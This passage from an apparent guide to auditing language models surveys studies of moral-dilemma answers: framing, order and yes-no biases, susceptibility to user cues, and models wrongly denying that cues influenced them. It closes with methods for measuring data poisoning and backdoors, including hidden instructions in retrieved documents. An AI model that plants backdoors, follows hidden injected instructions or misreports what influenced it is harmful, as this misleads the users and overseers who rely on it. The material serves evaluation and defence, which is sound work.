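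Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. Suppose a model faces 1,000 dilemmas between a younger and an older party and spares the younger one in 720. The effect is 0.72 − 0.28, or 0.44. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.50. The effect among the website's visitors was 0.49, so they spared the young about three times in four.

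Because the effect is an average, it can hide a rule that the model follows. A model that spared the young whenever they crossed legally, and the old whenever the young crossed illegally, could have an age effect near zero even though its choices were entirely predictable. An auditor who suspects this should calculate the effect separately for legal and illegal crossings.

A more basic drawback of the forced choice is that nobody can choose a tie, which was also a problem in the résumé comparisons in Sydney. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. When they had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose to treat the sexes equally when that was offered as a third option.

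The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray that the third option, equal treatment, was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". A less flattering wording had reduced support for it by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The team also had data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders with a neutral midpoint to show how much each factor should matter. Strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained, while the preference for high-status people disappeared. But each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards confirming those choices. An auditor of a language model can avoid much of this argument by running both versions, as with the résumés.

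### Turning answers into probabilities

Random variation and order effects complicate dilemma tests as they do résumé tests. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a way to handle both problems, from which much later practice derives. They wrote 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. They put each scenario to 28 models in three wordings, with the two actions in both orders, and collected several answers to each of the six versions.

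For each version $z$, the share of answers choosing an action estimates its probability, $p_z$. Averaging the six gives an overall probability, $\bar{p}$. The uncertainty of a probability $p$ is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 if the model always makes the same choice, about 0.72 if its choices split 80 to 20, and 1 if they split evenly.

Suppose one model answers every version at random, while another always picks whichever action comes first. Both choose each action half the time overall, so both have an overall entropy of 1. The difference appears within a single version, where the random model still has an entropy of 1 and the other has an entropy of 0. In general,

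$$H(\bar{p}) = \text{average } H(p_z) + \text{disagreement between versions}$$

All of the random model's uncertainty is in the average entropy. The model that picks the first action appears morally uncertain only because the layout of the question changes its answer, so all of its uncertainty is disagreement between versions. Scherrer and colleagues define consistency as one minus the disagreement, so the random model scores 1 and the model that picks the first action scores 0.

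In the clear cases, most of the 28 models usually chose the sensible action, though at least seven strongly favoured cheating at cards or taking a shortcut in a marathon. In the ambiguous cases, most were uncertain, but some of the larger ones clearly favoured one action. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 gave closely matching answers. All four, for example, favoured refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these firm answers, but they did not test this.

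If a model gave no valid answer to any attempt at a version, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5, so a refusal looks the same as indecision. An auditor should report refusals separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) later reused the scenarios and found that answers to the ambiguous ones still depended heavily on the type of question.

### Language models at the Moral Machine

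Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, described the pictures in text and generated 50,000 scenarios. Takemoto asked the models which of two cases was "better for autonomous driving". GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2 answered the full set, and GPT-4 answered 10,000. Three models gave a clear choice at least 95% of the time, and the small Llama 2 did so about 80% of the time. Takemoto left out a larger Llama 2 because it hardly ever chose.

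PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for reasons, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, even where it had chosen the outcome with more deaths. A test that collected only the explanations would have wrongly suggested that the model favoured saving more lives.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. Many of them made the same choices as people, but more rigidly. The effect for saving humans over pets was about 0.6 among people and above 0.9 for GPT-4, which means that people saved the humans about 80% of the time and GPT-4 more than 95%.

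To compare a model with people overall, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated a distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the nine effects. The closest model, a version of GPT-4, was at a distance of 0.6, the same as a model that differed from people by 0.2 on every effect. Two small Gemma models were at about 2.0. Larger open models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. One update to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed the effect for saving pedestrians over passengers from −0.7 to 0.7, which means the model went from saving the passengers about 85% of the time to saving the pedestrians about 85% of the time.

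A short distance is not necessarily a good result. Imagine a model that matches people exactly except that it ignores age, sex, fitness and social status, as Germany's official guidelines for self-driving cars require. Using the human effects in the study, its distance would be

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.62$$

which is about the same as GPT-4's. The auditor needs the nine separate effects to tell an impartial model from one that exaggerates human preferences.

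All 52 models are now old. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues gave newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, a simpler choice of which of two groups to save, each with one to ten people. They tried every combination of group sizes in both orders and repeated each comparison eight times. Adding a short cue, such as a sentence about which group the user preferred, still shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average.

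### Across languages

A chatbot may give different moral advice in different languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 short dilemmas based on the Moral Machine and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. They presented the options in both orders, which made 98,440 prompts. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of each answer, roughly "the car should save", and had the model finish the sentence.

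They tested 19 models on the six contrasts between characters and measured the distance from human choices much as bin Ahmad and Takemoto did. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, were at a distance below 0.6. GPT-4o mini, which never preferred pets to humans, was the furthest from human choices, largely because it made nearly the same choice every time.

These distances are not directly comparable with those in the 52-model study, because Jin and colleagues measured differences in probability, which are half as large as differences in effect. If people spare the young 75% of the time and a model does so 95% of the time, the gap is 0.20 in probability and 0.40 in effect. A distance of 0.6 in the multilingual study would therefore be 1.2 on the 52-model study's scale, before adjusting for the different number of contrasts.

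The best-matching model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. For most models, the distance was only weakly related to the number of people who speak a language. The distance for Luxembourgish was 0.37, slightly lower than for Chinese. This is mildly reassuring for speakers of small languages, though it shows only that the models were about as far from them as from speakers of large languages.

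The differences between languages are harder to interpret. A clumsy translation could change a choice, and Jin and colleagues had people check the translations in 44 languages but not in the other 63. They also had to match model answers grouped by language with human answers grouped by country, so the test treats Spanish in Spain and Spanish in Mexico as the same language. An auditor of a product sold in only a few countries can do better by having local speakers write and answer the dilemmas.

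### Across ethical framings

Companies usually give a model standing instructions, and some of these amount to an ethical position. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested how much such instructions matter. They gave 14 models 27 scenarios from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems* and told them to answer as an ethics expert. In nine of the ten conditions, the prompt also named a moral outlook to follow. Each model answered each scenario once under each condition, for a total of 3,780 answers. Ding and colleagues also checked by hand whether each explanation contradicted the choice.

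| Instruction | Answers of "yes, pull the lever" | Explanation contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (produce the best outcome) | 82% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| No moral outlook named | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology (follow moral duties) | 63% | 14% |
| Obey the law | 37% | 7% |
| Loyalty to family | 31% | 9% |

The gap between 82% and 31% is far too large to be chance, but the one between 66% and 63% could easily be, because each row has only 378 answers and nobody repeated the questions. The averages are also hard to interpret, because "yes" means saving five people in one scenario and paying a bribe in another, and some scenarios, as the paper lists them, leave out what the lever does.

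Individual scenarios are more informative. In one, the models saved a best friend instead of five strangers 81% of the time when told to be loyal to family, but only 13% when told to be fair.

Ding and colleagues also compared the models' answers with votes by the game's players, and report that the best-matching models agreed with the majority only 59% of the time. This comparison is shaky because the paper's list of scenarios shows 38% of players willing to sacrifice themselves for five others, while its results show 82% public support for self-sacrifice.

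The effect of the instructions doesn't depend on those votes, and it is another reason to test a hospital's chatbot with the hospital's own instructions.

### Grading the reasoning

Forced choices can't distinguish a model that weighed the sister's interests from one that overlooked them but chose the same action. *MoReBench* (2025) grades what the model considered. In somewhat more than half of its 1,000 scenarios, the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act by itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, and a second expert reviewed each set.

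Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential). For the doctor's case, a short set might give +3 for considering the sister's plans to have a child, +2 for suggesting that the doctor first try to persuade the patient, and −3 for advice that breaks the law. The weights, ignoring signs, add up to 8. An answer that considers the sister's plans and stays within the law, but doesn't suggest persuasion, earns 3 points for each of the first two and none for the third. That is 6 out of 8, or 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Real sets have at least 20 criteria.

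Another language model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, because checking thousands of answers by hand is impractical. *MoReBench* compared such judges with human experts on 7,176 decisions and chose GPT-oss-120b. It scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy for the model or type of scenario it handled worst. The most accurate judge scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much. Errors of that size should partly average out over hundreds of scenarios, but an auditor should not rely on a single grade. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark has a second score that penalises length.

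The criteria should reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it reaches. To check this, experts wrote careful 500-word arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference. This is good evidence that the criteria don't favour either conclusion, though 30 cases could miss a small bias. The scores also show that the criteria are demanding, since even experts earned only about half marks.

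*MoReBench* found that larger models did not consistently reason better about these cases, and that scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict the results well. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) questions whether low scores show a lack of ability. It had models write their own grading criteria for 100 of the cases, and the best of them covered 89% of the considerations in the experts' lists, so these models could identify most of the relevant points when asked to list them. This is a serious objection for a researcher studying what models can do, but it matters less to an auditor of the hospital's chatbot, because the doctor will read the advice and not a list of everything the model could have mentioned.

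### Trolley problems or everyday cases

Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* points out that a stark choice between two groups of victims is rare in real life, and that safer self-driving cars may make it rarer. Awad and colleagues admit that their dilemmas also unrealistically assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die.

They reply that society has to agree on a rule before such a case occurs, however rare it is. Azim Shariff, one of the experiment's authors, further argued to Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road, which seems to raise no moral question on any one trip, affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die over millions of trips. He calls this the "statistical trolley problem". This is a strong argument for testing the software that positions cars, but a much weaker one for asking a chatbot about trolleys, unless the answers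 predict how the chatbot behaves in its actual job, which none of these studies tested.

Jin and colleagues defend trolley cases because psychologists have long used them and because a tester can vary one feature at a time and produce new cases that no model has seen in training. Everyday cases are harder to compare. If a model advises one doctor to speak up and another to keep quiet, the two cases may differ in many ways, and the auditor can't tell which difference changed the advice. Scherrer and colleagues nonetheless based their scenarios on situations in which users might ask for advice, and *MoReBench* drew many of its cases from everyday problems at work and among friends. For a product with a known use, such cases are the better starting point, because a failure in the test could also happen to a user.

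An auditor can get most of the advantages of both because the Moral Machine's method of random variation works on any kind of case. For the hospital, the auditor could write 1,000 versions of the case of the patient and his sister, randomly varying whether she is already pregnant, how severe the disease is, and why the patient wants to keep it secret. Suppose the chatbot advises telling her in 300 of the 500 versions where she is pregnant and in 200 of the other 500. The effect of the pregnancy is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20, and the hospital's doctors can discuss whether it ought to matter that much.

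## Checking whether moral answers are stable and how to judge them

The 1,000 versions of the sister's case would show how much her pregnancy changes the chatbot's advice. An auditor also needs to vary details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. If the advice changes as easily with the wording as with the pregnancy, the doctor can't treat it as a judgement about the patient and his sister.

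### Order and labels

Suppose the auditor asks each of three models many times whether the doctor should tell the sister or keep the secret. The table shows how often each model would advise telling her.

| Model | "Tell" listed first | "Tell" listed second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | about 50% |
| Always advises telling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

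If "tell" always comes first, the model that picks the first option looks as decisive as the one that always advises telling. If the order is random, the model that picks the first option looks as indifferent as the one that answers at random. The auditor can distinguish all three models only by recording the results for each order separately.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reduces such records to two numbers. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that advise telling when that option comes first, and $p_2$ the share when it comes second. Then

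$$\text{stance} = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad \text{pull of position} = p_1 - p_2$$

The model that always picks the first option has a stance of 0 and a pull of 1. The one that always advises telling has a stance of 1 and a pull of 0, and the random model scores about 0 on both. A model with shares of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.4 on both, so it leans towards telling, but the order of the options affects its answers as much as the case does.

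Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements could not be upheld. That conclusion is fair for tests that used a single format, but too broad for those that varied the order and wording, as Scherrer and colleagues did.

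### Saying no to everything

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" both when the user asks whether to leave the call and when the user asks whether to stay on it, the user has no usable advice.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people on moral questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to the models and to 285 people in the United States. The second, with 474 new participants, reworded dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The third used everyday situations adapted from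 a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media reports that in these situations the gap between "yes" and "no" versions averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

The models also showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. One question was whether to quit a job that the user hates but that helps many people. On questions of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to change anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A model's "no" to "Do you quit?" might reflect altruism, omission bias or a habit of saying "no". To tell which, the auditor needs versions of the question that separately vary which option is altruistic, which requires action and which corresponds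 to "yes".

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find where these biases came from. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both, while the pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. This is good evidence that chatbot training introduced them, at least in that family of models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also leaned towards "no" on questions that weren't about morality, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

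Reversing the question can reveal a bias without showing its cause. A model may favour or avoid "yes" because of the word itself, because it often comes first in the list of options, or because it affirms what the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by varying the question, the order and the labels independently, in 1.35 million requests to ten recent models. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias in either direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning had a yes-no bias of −0.91, made up of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last.

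GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a yes-no bias of only −0.08. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever way round the question was put. In the yes-or-no version, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. An audit that only reversed the question would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model in the study and Luna among the best.

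Huang found two ways around the problem. One was to have models rate how acceptable each action was on a numerical scale, which produced fairly consistent answers. The other was to let models state a decision in their own words and have a second model classify it. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results tracked the numerical ratings closely. An auditor should still check a sample by hand, because two classifiers can make the same mistake.

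### Should and should not

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob the store and, in a separate request, with the statement that he should not. A more complicated version stated that he should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Each model answered every version 30 times.

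Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. These are the average rates of endorsement across all 14 dilemmas:

| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should not achieve the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

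The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they disagreed about three times in four whatever the statement proposed. This looks like the same lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, and it explains the numbers better than a tendency to recommend acts such as robbery whenever someone argues against them.

Counting disagreement with "should not" as endorsement also exaggerates the problem. Someone who rejects "he should not" may think the action permissible without recommending it, though the models almost never took that position explicitly. More often, the decision did not match the reasoning. Two people read 198 answers in full and found that 39 of the 102 the simple count treated as endorsements were not. In 26 of the 198, the reasoning contradicted the decision, perhaps partly because the format required the decision first.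 Based on the two readers' coding, overall support for the actions was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a gap of 8 points, compared with the small models' 53.

The answers were still unstable at a temperature of zero. Step-by-step reasoning made them more stable in the only pair compared, Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning. The largest gap between any two of the four wordings was 47 points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

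### The story and the instructions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took their cases from the same forum as Cheung and colleagues. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which a narrator describes a quarrel and asks who was wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all of them preserved the central conflict. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. A model's verdict on a rewrite counted as flipped if it differed from the verdict that model gave most often in three readings of the original.

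| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Added hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person without the forum's slang | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| No instructions, so the model gives free advice | 55.0% |

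For comparison, when the models read each original post three times, their verdicts varied for 8.3% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of trivial edits as noise. That is too generous, because three readings give more chances for a different verdict than one edited version does. For GPT-4.1, trivial edits flipped 7.3% of verdicts, while only 3.9% of posts received mixed verdicts without any edit.

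The change of narrator may explain only a small part of the third-person result. Retelling the story in the first person, without the forum's slang, already flipped 21.3% of verdicts, so the missing slang or the reworded question may matter more than whether the story begins with "I" or "the main person".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions given to the model matter more than the way the story is told. The table doesn't fully establish this, because the last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of posts for each of the four verdicts. In the full set, most posts blame the other person. Verdicts that blame nobody or everybody flip much more easily, so the choice of posts probably raised those three figures.

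The instructions still affect the verdicts enough to matter. The same models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they gave a verdict before an explanation, but in only 9.2% when they received the story without instructions. Many free answers offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgement. Some of the 55% may be sorting error, since two people who sorted a sample of free answers into the verdict categories agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

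### Pressure from the user

Blandfort and colleagues tested how social pressure affects answers. They asked each question about whom to save without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. In a cue, the user might express a preference or mention a survey. The cues shifted choices of whom to save by an average of 15 percentage points. Such cues also moved answers by 17.7 points on a set of questions about social stereotypes and by 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the questions without a cue moved answers by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

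Testing a cue in both directions reveals problems that testing only one would miss. Suppose a model choosing between young and old people saves each group half the time. A sentence favouring the young raises their share to 80%, but the same sentence favouring the old raises theirs only to 55%. The model looks neutral without a cue, but it is easier to sway towards the young. In roughly 40% of the cases where a model had seemed neutral about whom to save or about a stereotype, the cue worked significantly better in one direction than in the other.

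Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. DeepSeek usually saved six old people over five young ones, but when the user urged it to save the old, it chose the young in six of eight attempts. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but across the whole test of whom to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects ran opposite to the cue, compared with almost none on the everyday dilemmas.

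In the test of whom to save, step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play on the models by about 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of three sample answers that favoured one group, apparently because the models treated the samples as evidence of what the task required. An auditor should therefore test the model with any sample answers that the real product gives it.

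### When a change is a fault

Changing the order, labels or negation adds no facts to a case, so it is a fault if these changes alter the advice more often than repeating the same question does. A change in advice is harder to classify when the narrator is different. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how deliberate an action seems or how close the people seem. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same secret may also need different advice, because they have different duties.

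Added remarks also differ in what they reveal. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's behaviour, while "I don't think I did anything wrong here" shows only an attitude. Yet remarks like the second raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had tried to nudge his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea and asked whether he was in the wrong. When the second remark replaced his question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A human reader might also judge him more harshly without the self-doubt, so the switch isn't clearly a mistake.

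Whether omission bias is a flaw is partly a philosophical question. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model's answers that consistently reflect this distinction fit a recognisable moral position. Recommending that someone stay in a job mainly because staying requires no action is much harder to defend.

The audit plan should list several changes that should affect the advice and several that should not. For example, if the patient withdraws his objection, the chatbot should stop advising silence. Without changes of the first kind, a chatbot that recommends silence in every case would pass every check. Easy cases can also make a model look more robust than it is, because a change to the case is less likely to shift an answer the model already gives nearly 100% of the time. The auditor should include some cases where the model's answers are nearly evenly split.

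### Four standards for a moral answer

A stable answer can still be bad advice. One way to judge an answer is to survey the public and see whether they agree with it, since the people who live with a system's decisions have a good claim to influence them. But the result depends on whom the auditor asks, and a majority can be prejudiced. People's approval of a model's advice is weaker evidence still. Maier told Dolan that training models on what companies and users considered good behaviour had produced the biases his team found. In another study, people rated a model's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's, but Maier did not regard this as evidence that the model's advice was sounder.

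Experts can identify considerations that the public overlooks, such as the limits of medical confidentiality, but they also disagree, and their marking schemes can contain mistakes. The philosophers' criteria in *MoReBench* were supposed to cover points that most good answers would include. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* used GPT-5.4 to check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and found that 44% were too specific. For example, some required a model to raise a point "honestly", or combined two demands. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

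The higher scores don't prove that the original criteria were wrong. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models tested. Easier criteria raise every model's score, and the small model Gemma 3 4B reached 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9. The result does show that a score of 70 may depend as much on the marking scheme as on the model. An auditor can reduce this problem by having clinicians answer the same cases and marking their answers the same way.

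The third standard is the developer's published specification, which lets an auditor identify a broken promise without first settling the moral question. But the company wrote the specification, and it may be ambiguous or contradictory.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such weaknesses in OpenAI's specification. They randomly paired values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write more than 300,000 requests in which the paired values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The model has to choose between following the instruction and protecting the business from a bad decision.

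Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, which is large when the models' answers are far apart. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed the specification. A "problem" here is an answer that the majority called non-compliant or ambiguous.

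| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | At least one OpenAI model had a problem | All five had a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When five very different answers all fail, the specification may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found principles that contradicted each other. But the five models may also share a fault from similar training, so an auditor should read each case before blaming the specification. The judges often interpreted the specification differently too. Each pair agreed only about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single judge's verdict that a company broke its own rules is weak evidence.

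The fourth standard is the quality and consistency of the reasoning. It suits dilemmas because two careful answers can both score well even if they reach opposite conclusions. It can also catch a model that gives two doctors opposite principles. But it can miss a model that applies a terrible principle consistently, or one that writes a good explanation that had little to do with its choice.

For the hospital's chatbot, expert criteria are the best main standard, provided that clinicians, ethicists and patients all help to write them. The chatbot should also have to give stable answers to pass, since a good average score is little help to a doctor whose phrasing happens to produce bad advice. The developer's specification is useful for checking the developer's claims, and public opinion is useful for questions where professional guidance allows more than one answer.

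### Performance and competence

Researchers disagree about what a good score on any of these standards would prove. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* describes a roadmap for evaluating moral competence that Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2026. Haas and colleagues argue that current tests show at most moral performance, meaning that the model gives acceptable answers. They say moral competence would require more, including evidence that the model gives those answers for the right sort of reasons.

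*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* gives a more optimistic account. It reports that the best model's list of criteria covered 89% of the experts' points and that lists by four small models covered 81% to 86%, although the small models' ordinary answers scored only 53 to 58. As the paper notes, these results don't show whether a model bases its judgements on those points, or whether it would notice them in a messier situation.

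The distinction matters to an auditor because no test can include every case. A chatbot that gives good advice about the sister because it weighs confidentiality against harm will probably also do well with a patient who hides an infection from his wife, but one that has only learned what people usually say about genetic tests may not. Performance on the tested cases supports a claim about similar cases, but the auditor needs evidence of competence to generalise much further. Stability checks provide some of that evidence. If a model lists every consideration but changes its advice when "tell" becomes "not tell", something other than those considerations is deciding the answer.

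### Stated judgement and action

A model's behaviour may also differ from its stated moral judgements. A chatbot acts mainly by giving advice, so the Reddit test already shows a gap of this kind. The models blamed the narrator 38.2% of the time when they had to give a verdict, but only 9.2% of the time when someone simply told them the story.

Models' reports of what influenced their decisions are also unreliable. After some of the choices about whom to save and about stereotypes, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether the prompt had contained an attempt to influence them, and whether it had succeeded. Where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified it but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time. These denials can't all be true, but some may be, because if a cue lowers the rate of a choice from 50% to 30%, most of the individual answers could have been the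 same without it.

None of these studies let a model do anything beyond answering. For a chatbot that can send messages or open records, the auditor should build a realistic mock version of the hospital's system and test the case in it. A questionnaire would miss the failure if the chatbot said in 95 of 100 conversations that the doctor should not warn the sister without consent, but sent her a letter in 20 of 100 trials when asked to "deal with the family follow-up".

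### Looking inside the model

With white-box access, an auditor can examine what happens inside a model when it answers a dilemma. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined one small model as it processed 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a tool that identifies the model's active neurons (small units whose activity rises in response to particular kinds of text) and describes what each one responds to. They then counted the neurons whose descriptions related to ethics.

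These made up about 5% of the neurons the tool picked out, whatever the type of prompt. They ranked higher in trolley problems, where the top one was typically third, compared with ninth in broader moral questions and role-play. Other prominent neurons responded to the setting, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11.

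Dasdan and colleagues reject conclusions such as ethics playing only a 5% part in the model's decisions, or the lever mattering more than the victims. A few neurons can have a large effect, and many neurons without an ethical label may contribute to a moral judgement. In addition, an AI system wrote the descriptions, nobody checked them on these prompts, and the researchers kept only one answer to each prompt.

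They distinguish four things an audit could measure: how common ethics-related activity is, how prominent it is, what the model answers, and whether the activity causes the answer. Their study covers the first three. To test the fourth, an auditor would have to change the activity and see whether the advice changes, as Karvonen and Marks did when they neutralised the pattern associated with race. In the sister's case, the auditor could suppress activity associated with confidentiality and, separately, with the words "yes" and "no". If only the second changed the advice, the chatbot's paragraph about the patient's privacy would be poor evidence of why it recommended silence.

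## Measuring what poisoned data does to a learning system

To measure how vulnerable a system is to poisoned data, an auditor deliberately adds poisoned records to the training data, trains a model on it, and compares that model with one trained only on clean records. Looking for a backdoor in a finished model without access to its training data requires other methods.

### Where outsiders' data gets in

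A hospital's chatbot takes in strangers' text at several points. One is pre-training, when the developer trains the model on web pages, which anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset. Researchers at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, showed how to hide fake medical articles in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see them but a program gathering training text might collect them.

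Developers also buy datasets and pay contractors to write fine-tuning examples or label recordings and scans. A dishonest contractor can change what a model learns by editing a column of labels. Outsiders may be able to corrupt labels too, as the SkyScan team tried to do with false radio broadcasts.

Many developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a group of users could poison the data by rating bad answers highly. This kind of poisoning may require a larger share of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request.

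The chatbot may also look up documents while it answers. A false document can change an answer without any training, and it can contain hidden instructions as well as false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that hidden instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents. The effect of false documents is also easier to measure than that of poisoned training data, which requires a new model for every dose. The auditor puts false documents into a copy of the hospital's document store, asks the same questions with and without them, and counts the answers that change.

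### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning makes the model perform badly in general. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong about particular inputs, such as questions about one vaccine. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when a trigger is present.

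What an auditor has to measure depends on the aim of the poisoning. Overall accuracy reveals general damage, but an auditor who measures only that can easily miss a backdoor or a model that is wrong only about one vaccine.

### The controlled experiment

The auditor starts with a clean dataset and makes copies with different numbers of poisoned records, perhaps 0, 50, 100, 250 and 500. The starting model, the training settings and the number of training steps stay the same. The auditor trains models on each copy, then gives them some prompts with the trigger, some without it, and some with only a similar phrase.

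The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing phrases that resemble the trigger. If both are high, the backdoor rarely activates without its exact trigger, so testers are unlikely to find it by chance.

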